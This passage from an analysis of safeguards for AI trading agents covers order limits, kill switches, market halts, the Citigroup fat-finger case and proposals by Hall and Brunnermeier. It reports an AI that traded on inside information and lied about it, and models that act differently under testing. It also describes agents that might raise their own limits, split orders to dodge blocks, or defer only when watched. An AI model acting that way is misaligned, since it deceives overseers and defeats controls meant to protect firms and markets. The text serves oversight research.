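A learned policy could make the same mistake. High volume probably means that an order is easier to fill on most days, so an agent trained on ordinary days could learn to trade more when volume rises. A reward based on VWAP would do little to correct this. If an agent sells a constant share of volume while the price falls steadily from 100 to 95, both its average price and VWAP are about 97.5, so its reward is roughly zero even if its own selling caused much of the fall. A reward based on the starting price of 100 would penalize the same trades by about 2.5 per contract.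 A cap on the agent's share of trading would not be enough either, because the 2010 algorithm aimed for only 9 per cent. The agent would also need a limit on price or on the number of contracts it may sell per minute.

### Citigroup: a limit on each order but not on the total

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that the trader typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. Several controls then stopped parts of it:

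| Stage | Stopped | Left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the order | | $444bn |
| Two blocks that the trader could not override | $248bn | $196bn |
| Checks on arrival in the trading system | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions while the algorithm was trading | $163bn | about $26bn |

The trader also received 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed to be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a second window showing a total of about $196 billion.

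The trader entered the order at 08:56 and cancelled it at 09:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The damage could have been far worse if the algorithm had not been spreading its sales over the rest of the day, because it had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion of shares it received.

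Citigroup's London desk had no firm limit on the total value of such an order, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. London did limit each company's shares to $2 billion, but the mistaken order averaged about $1.3 billion per company, so an average part of it could pass. The limit was about 12,000 times the intended order's average of about $166,000 per company. Citigroup had also raised the level of another control during the volatile early months of Covid and had not checked since whether the new level still worked.

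Human monitoring added little protection. It was a public holiday in Britain, and a team that had just taken over another's duties passed on none of 284 alerts. A separate risk team saw only eight of them because its software filtered out the rest, and it emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million.

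An agent like Aiden would not necessarily catch this error, because it takes the size of the client's order as given and tries to trade it well. It might also behave unpredictably with an order thousands of times larger than any in its training. If an agent that chooses its own positions learns that the firm blocks orders above a certain size, it can place many smaller ones, so the firm also has to limit their total size.

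### What a clean record would prove

Knight's software, the 2010 algorithm and Citigroup's system did not use reinforcement learning. An absence of public failures among reinforcement-learning traders would be only weak evidence that they are safe.

A firm that loses its own money has little reason to disclose that a learned policy caused the loss. Regulators publish detailed accounts mainly when a failure is large or breaks a rule. Even then, the investigation may focus on missing controls, as it did at Knight and Citigroup, rather than on how the software made its decisions. A loss that an automatic limit cuts short may never become public.

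There may also have been few opportunities for a failure. Suppose it were known that ten reinforcement-learning systems had each run for five years without a serious accident. That record would still be consistent with each system having a 6 per cent chance of an accident every year, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 50 combined years of operation is 4.5 per cent. If all ten systems had narrow tasks and strict limits, their record would provide almost no evidence about an agent free to choose its own positions and leverage.

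A log of the orders a safety layer changed or blocked would be better evidence than public losses, because it could reveal a dangerous policy even at a firm that had never had a serious loss.

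## Limits outside the agent: firm controls, kill switches and market halts

Knight and Citigroup lost money under rules that already required automatic limits on orders. The main US rule is the SEC's Market Access Rule (15c3-5), adopted in 2010. The EU's technical standard, RTS 6, took effect in 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The US and EU rules both make the firm that sends the orders responsible for these limits, so a learned policy has to pass the same checks as any other trading program.

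### One order and the checks it meets

Suppose an agent wants to buy 50,000 shares that last traded at 20. Its firm blocks any order priced more than 3 per cent from the last trade or worth more than 1 million. The firm has also set a credit limit of 10 million, of which the agent has used 9.4 million.

The agent first offers 21 a share, 5 per cent above the last trade, and the price check blocks the order. It then offers 20.10, but the size check blocks the order because it is worth 1,005,000. The agent tries two orders of 25,000 shares instead. The first passes and brings the total to about 9.9 million. The credit check blocks the second because it would bring the total to 10.4 million.

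Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to reject orders that exceed its price or size limits, look like duplicates, or would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. RTS 6 also requires a cap on the number of messages and a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat an execution. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system must disable it until a designated staff member turns it back on. This limit would be suited to a fault like Knight's, in which the software kept filling orders that were already complete.

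Neither rule sets numerical limits, so each firm chooses its own. Citigroup's still let $189 billion of the mistaken order reach its trading algorithm. The American rule requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". For a learning agent, this should mean that the agent's own software can't change them. If a higher limit would bring more profit and the agent can raise it, training will reward the agent for raising it.

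After an order is sent, RTS 6 requires the responsible trader and a separate risk team to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average pace, unwanted positions would have grown by about $12 million in those five seconds and $150 million in the first minute, so alerts can't replace automatic limits.

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order, so it can stop one agent without stopping the rest. Cancelling orders doesn't sell what the agent has already bought. The text of 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch.

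The last control is the exchange's power to halt trading. American exchanges pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a moving band for 15 seconds. For most large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous close halts the whole share market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent halts it again. Neither of these halts applies after 3.25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

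Neither SEC Rule 15c3-5 nor the EU's RTS 6 covers an agent that trades spot bitcoin. The checks these rules require would also miss the collusion that Dou and colleagues found, because each order was modest and prices moved less than under competition.

### When a learning model counts as changed

RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before they deploy or substantially update it. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets, and that it keeps working under stress. A person chosen by senior management must approve it. The firm must then introduce it cautiously, with preset limits on its orders, its positions, and the number of instruments it trades and venues it uses.

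Firms must also assess their systems every year, with a stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test shows whether the computers can handle that load, but not what a policy would do if prices fell by 15 per cent overnight. The American rule requires a yearly review of the controls and a certificate from the chief executive, but does not prescribe tests for the algorithm itself.

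RTS 6 is hard to apply to an agent that keeps learning as it trades. Someone must review every material change in advance, and the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The standard doesn't define "material" or "substantial". Ordinary software clearly changes when a programmer writes new code, but a policy that updates after every trade may change thousands of times a day without anyone making the changes. Reviewing every update is impossible, but if none counts as material, the agent can drift into trading in a way that nobody approved.

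One solution is to define a change by what the agent does. The firm could run the new policy and the last approved one through the same 10,000 recorded situations, and call for a review if the average order size differs by more than 10 per cent. Comparing the new policy only with the previous day's would miss gradual changes. If orders grew by 0.5 per cent a day, no daily check would trigger a review, but after 100 days they would be 65 per cent larger. The situations should include crises, because an update can change what the agent does in a crash without changing what it does on ordinary days.

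It is simpler to switch learning off during live trading and treat each retrained version as a new release. Nasdaq does roughly this with its weekly retraining.

### What firms told British supervisors

The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of financial firms' use of AI in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of firms that completed the survey used AI agents to help people make decisions. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46 per cent of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22 per cent. Only 2 per cent gave an agent broad autonomy.

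*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised a Financial Times account of the same survey, in which fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades. JPMorgan does use learning agents for clients' orders, but in those cases the client has already decided what to buy or sell.

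In one survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms reported a deep understanding of these systems, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. This would be a serious weakness for trading software, because RTS 6 holds a firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires it to understand that software well enough to comply. But the survey covered all kinds of AI, so the firms with poor understanding may not use these systems to trade.

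Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they reported on themselves. Their answers suggest that autonomous trading is still rare in Britain, as *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also reported. The answers don't show whether the firms' limits and kill switches work. The Citigroup investigation is better evidence on that, though it covers one firm and followed an accident.

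### Hall's two agents

In his 2024 speech, Hall asked what could go wrong if deep neural networks chose and carried out trades by themselves. He imagined two such agents, Val and Flo, and stressed that he was describing a possible future, not the market at the time.

Val learns from past prices and economic data what an asset should be worth, then buys when the price is below that and sells when it is above it. Its managers can refine its reward by having people choose between pairs of its proposed actions. One drawback, Hall points out, is that nobody then knows exactly what the reward is.

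One danger is that a trading network might suddenly flip from buying to selling after tiny changes in its inputs. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see, and a neural network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Suppose a simplified trading agent adds up 300 indicators, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and buys if the total is positive. If every indicator moves by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 1.5. If they move by the same amount in random directions, the total typically changes by only 0.09. Tests on random or past prices would therefore probably miss the problem. When the signal did flip, Hall adds, people would struggle to tell whether the network had made a mistake or had found real information in prices.

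The other danger is that the market changes in a way Val can't adapt to, and this danger grows if Val succeeds. If Val outperforms people, investors will give it more money and human traders will leave. As more money follows one strategy, it takes more leverage to earn the same return. Hall, who began trading in the 1990s, compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders. The fund nearly collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Its value-at-risk calculations left out older data from volatile periods such as 1987.

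More training can reduce these dangers but not remove them, so Hall concludes that trading agents must have internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. He holds managers responsible for the results, including any loss that occurs because they chose a complex network over a simpler model. Hall also mentions a safer approach that he understood firms were already using, in which a neural network looks for trading signals and a more predictable algorithm acts on them. He accepts that similar stop-loss rules can cause waves of selling.

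Flo studies other traders and mostly ignores value. Suppose it predicts a fund will have to sell a large block of shares at the end of the month. Flo sells first at 100, the fund's sales push the price down to 97, and Flo buys back with a profit of 3 a share. Its early sales also make the fall steeper. Val loses money when supply and demand shift suddenly, but Flo can profit from such shifts, so it may learn to amplify them. It might behave well on every ordinary day and amplify them only in a crisis.

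A stop limit would be little use against Flo, because such limits trigger when an agent loses money, and Flo would be making money while doing the damage.

### Training on the rulebook and testing the result

Hall suggests training agents like Flo on the rules against market abuse. He cites 2022 research in which Anthropic trained a language model to judge its own answers against a written "constitution". Regulators or exchanges could require firms to use their rulebooks in the same way. Hall doubts that this needs a new legal requirement, because managers must already ensure their algorithms comply. Each firm would have to adapt the training to its own model, correct it when the agent's behaviour departed from what regulators intended, and repeat it so that later training did not erase what the agent had learned of the rules.

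This approach suits language models, which can take written rules as input, better than the agents in most of the studies described so far. Those agents are policies that turn prices into orders, so their developers have to translate each rule into a penalty, a blocked action or a recogniser like the one Byrd trained to spot spoofing. A limit on position size is easy to translate, but a ban on giving a false impression of demand is much harder, because whether a trader has broken it depends on why they placed and then cancelled an order.

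An agent that has been told the rules may still break them. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told an AI system to comply with securities law and maximise profit. The system traded on inside information and then lied about it. Hall wants tests that distinguish an agent that values compliance from one that has only learned to avoid getting caught.

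His third proposal is a new kind of stress test, an adversarial one that searches for the scenario in which the agent behaves worst. Ordinary tests replay a past crisis or a written scenario and check whether the firm stays solvent. In an adversarial test, testers could start with a 5 per cent fall in prices and measure how much the agent sells. They would then adjust trading volume, price gaps and other traders' orders a little at a time, always in the direction that makes the agent sell more.

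They could find an agent like Flo by running the same shock with and without it. If the simulated market falls by 5 per cent without the agent and 8 per cent with it, the agent is amplifying the shock, even if its account looks healthy. Hall wants firms to repeat these tests because an agent can forget what it learned and other agents can influence what it learns next.

Passing a test is still limited evidence that an agent will behave well in a real market. Brunnermeier notes that some language models have behaved differently when they had clues that someone was testing them, in experiments designed to provoke this behaviour. A simpler trading policy could behave well only in the simulator without recognising the test, because if simulated prices differ slightly from real ones, the policy may respond to that difference.

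### What the Bank of England added in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to raise it first with the firms involved and then with regulators. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The threat to liquidity bears directly on kill switches, because a market that depends on agents to buy and sell is harder to switch off.

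In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) whether authorities need a way to restrict or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, much as circuit breakers and kill switches do now. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. She left both as open questions for research.

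Breeden thought it unrealistic to keep a person involved in every action an agent takes. An agent that sends one order a second produces 23,400 orders in an American trading day. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each order would need 195 hours.

The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are studying the problem together. Their Project Logos puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to learn which design features lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes this testing as part of the Bank's reply to members of Parliament who had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

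The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought agents had so far seen only limited use in the most important financial functions, and wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give agents. It also warned that agents could amplify market stress even if each one worked as intended. If so, even perfect controls at every firm would not be enough to keep the market stable.

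### Why Brunnermeier calls the kill switch an illusion

Brunnermeier argues that circuit breakers and kill switches are "partly an illusion". He starts from what he calls asymmetric understanding, meaning that AI agents can learn how people and regulators respond, but people may be unable to predict what the agents will do. An agent that understands a halt rule can exploit it, for example by pushing the price to the threshold to freeze out its rivals, or by taking a position that will profit when trading reopens.

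A market halt rule can make traders rush to sell before the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a share trades at 93.50, a halt begins at 93, and the price is equally likely to fall to 93 or rise to 95. Without the halt, a trader who waits can still sell at 93 if the price falls, so waiting is worth 94 on average and the trader holds on. With the halt, the trader can't sell at 93 and has to wait for the market to reopen. If it would reopen at 90, waiting is worth only 92.50 on average, so the trader sells at once and helps push the price towards the threshold. A profit-seeking agent could learn to sell early in this way without knowing that the rule exists, as long as it observes how far the price has fallen.

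A more drastic measure, a kill switch for all AI trading, would interrupt hedges halfway, set off margin calls and remove the algorithms that supply most of the market's liquidity. It may become impossible to use, because human traders could not replace the algorithms, just as cash could not replace electronic payments. If Hall is right that successful agents will drive people out of the market, few human traders would be left to take over.

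Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped to contain flash crashes. He mainly proposes dividing the market into a slow venue for simple orders and a fast one dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, regulators could shut it and let essential trading move to the slow one. The split would reduce liquidity on ordinary days but make a kill switch more credible and preserve human trading skills.

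He also suggests requiring human approval for trades above a certain size. If the threshold is too high, the agent can do harm with trades that don't need approval. If it is too low, people will get so many requests that they approve everything, much as the trader at Citigroup clicked through 711 warnings. A more basic problem is that people can't judge a trade they don't understand, so requiring their approval makes them liable for it without giving them real control.

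Brunnermeier would limit collusion by making it harder for agents to see which of them stopped colluding and to respond quickly. An exchange could process orders in batches at random times and publish less detailed data, which should weaken strategies that depend on past prices. But Dou and colleagues' agents also traded too cautiously in noisy markets, where they could not detect each other's behaviour, so publishing less detailed data might not restore competition.

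### What has happened before and after halts

The evidence on halts is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and co-authors model investors who trade to share risk. In their model, a circuit breaker lowers prices, increases volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. This result supports the magnet effect, but it is theoretical.

China's experience fits the theory. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large shares fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. On both 4 and 7 January the index fell by 5 per cent, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of the market reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading.

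By contrast, an industry working group concluded that the American halts of March 2020 appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold for a halt on four days that month. It closed down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 per cent on the first three, so the halts did not end the declines, and it recovered to close 5.2 per cent down on the fourth. It never reached the 13 per cent threshold.

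The gap between thresholds may explain part of the contrast. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. In the United States, the next threshold was six points away and would have brought only another short halt. But the two markets differed in many other ways, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

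Very short pauses can work when the problem is a temporary lack of buyers. During the 2010 flash crash, trading in S&P 500 futures stopped automatically for five seconds. Futures prices stabilised when trading resumed, then recovered. But many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because the pause did not apply to them.

Halting some securities but not others can cause new problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns by buying one and selling the other, but they can't do this while either is paused. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning.

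### Stopping one agent safely

Brunnermeier's objection is much stronger against a switch for all AI trading than against a switch for one agent. If one firm stops a faulty agent, other traders can usually take its place. If Knight's staff had been able to stop all its orders in the first minute, the market would have lost one broker for a while and Knight would have avoided most of its losses.

Stopping even a single agent can leave the firm with a dangerous position. Suppose an agent buys shares worth 10 million and begins selling futures to hedge the full amount, but the firm stops it when it has sold only 4 million. The remaining 6 million is unhedged, so a 5 per cent fall in the market would cost the firm 300,000.

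A better switch would first block orders that increase risk, then pass the positions to a simple program that can only hedge or reduce them, and cancel everything only if that program failed too. The firm would need to practise this in a simulator, because a backup that nobody has used may not work in a crisis. The program would also need a limit on how quickly it sells, or it could cause the crash that the switch is meant to prevent.

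### A reward that is incomplete on purpose

Brunnermeier argues that alignment must ultimately come from within the agent. A human trader who breaks a limit risks dismissal or prosecution, but an AI system responds only to its objective, its training and the constraints on it. The threat of punishment therefore won't correct a reward that omits something important. For example, an agent that maximises return under a value-at-risk limit may take on risks that the limit doesn't measure.

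His proposal is to tell the agent that its reward is incomplete. The agent treats profit, instructions and training examples as evidence about what people really want, and learns more from the way regulators and central banks behave. A simple version would be

$$U = \text{profit} - \theta \times \text{harm}$$

where $\theta$ is how much people object to a certain kind of harm to the market. The agent doesn't know $\theta$ and has to estimate it.

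Suppose a trade would earn 10 and cause 40 units of harm. The agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody objects, so that $\theta$ is 0, and a 20 per cent chance that $\theta$ is 1. The trade is then worth either 10 or −30, an average of 2. If the agent asks a supervisor who knows the answer, the supervisor will allow the trade in the first case and block it in the second, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent does better by asking. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose 2017 work Brunnermeier cites, studied this reasoning in a problem called the off-switch game. In general,

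$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of letting a well-informed supervisor decide, and the right side is the value of the better of two options, trading without asking or not trading. If the agent is certain that profit is its only objective, it values the trade at 10 whatever the supervisor thinks, so it has no reason to accept being stopped.

The agent can also learn from a blocked trade. If supervisors block 90 per cent of harmful trades and 10 per cent of harmless ones, a block raises the agent's estimated probability that people object from 20 to 69 per cent. The same trade is then worth about −18, so the agent stops proposing it.

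This gives the agent a reason to accept correction, but only while three conditions hold. First, the supervisor has to be competent. In the example, if the supervisor judges correctly less than 57 per cent of the time, the agent does better by trading without asking. This is a real possibility because, as Brunnermeier warns, people may not understand an agent's trades. Second, asking has to be quick, since a price difference that lasts a fraction of a second will be gone before anybody replies. Third, the agent has to remain uncertain. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that nobody objects, asking adds only 0.3 to the value of the trade, and a small delay would outweigh that.

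Regulators punish only the manipulation that they detect, so an agent that infers preferences from behaviour may also wrongly conclude that they don't mind the rest. That is close to the attitude that Hall wants tests to rule out.

Verification is the most serious problem. An agent that defers because it is uncertain and one that defers only when it expects a check can send identical orders for years. As an option for those who want to avoid blunt rules, Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors could vet AI models as they vet the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need against bad loans. But he argues that people may be unable to verify an agent's objective from outside, and that complicated bank rules encourage firms to game them. Both are reasons not to rely on such vetting.

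A firm can test an outside limit directly, without understanding the agent, by sending an order that should fail and checking that the system blocks it. Such a test also checks a control that is needed when the agent's reward is incomplete, because the agent can defer to a supervisor only if the supervisor has a working way to stop it.
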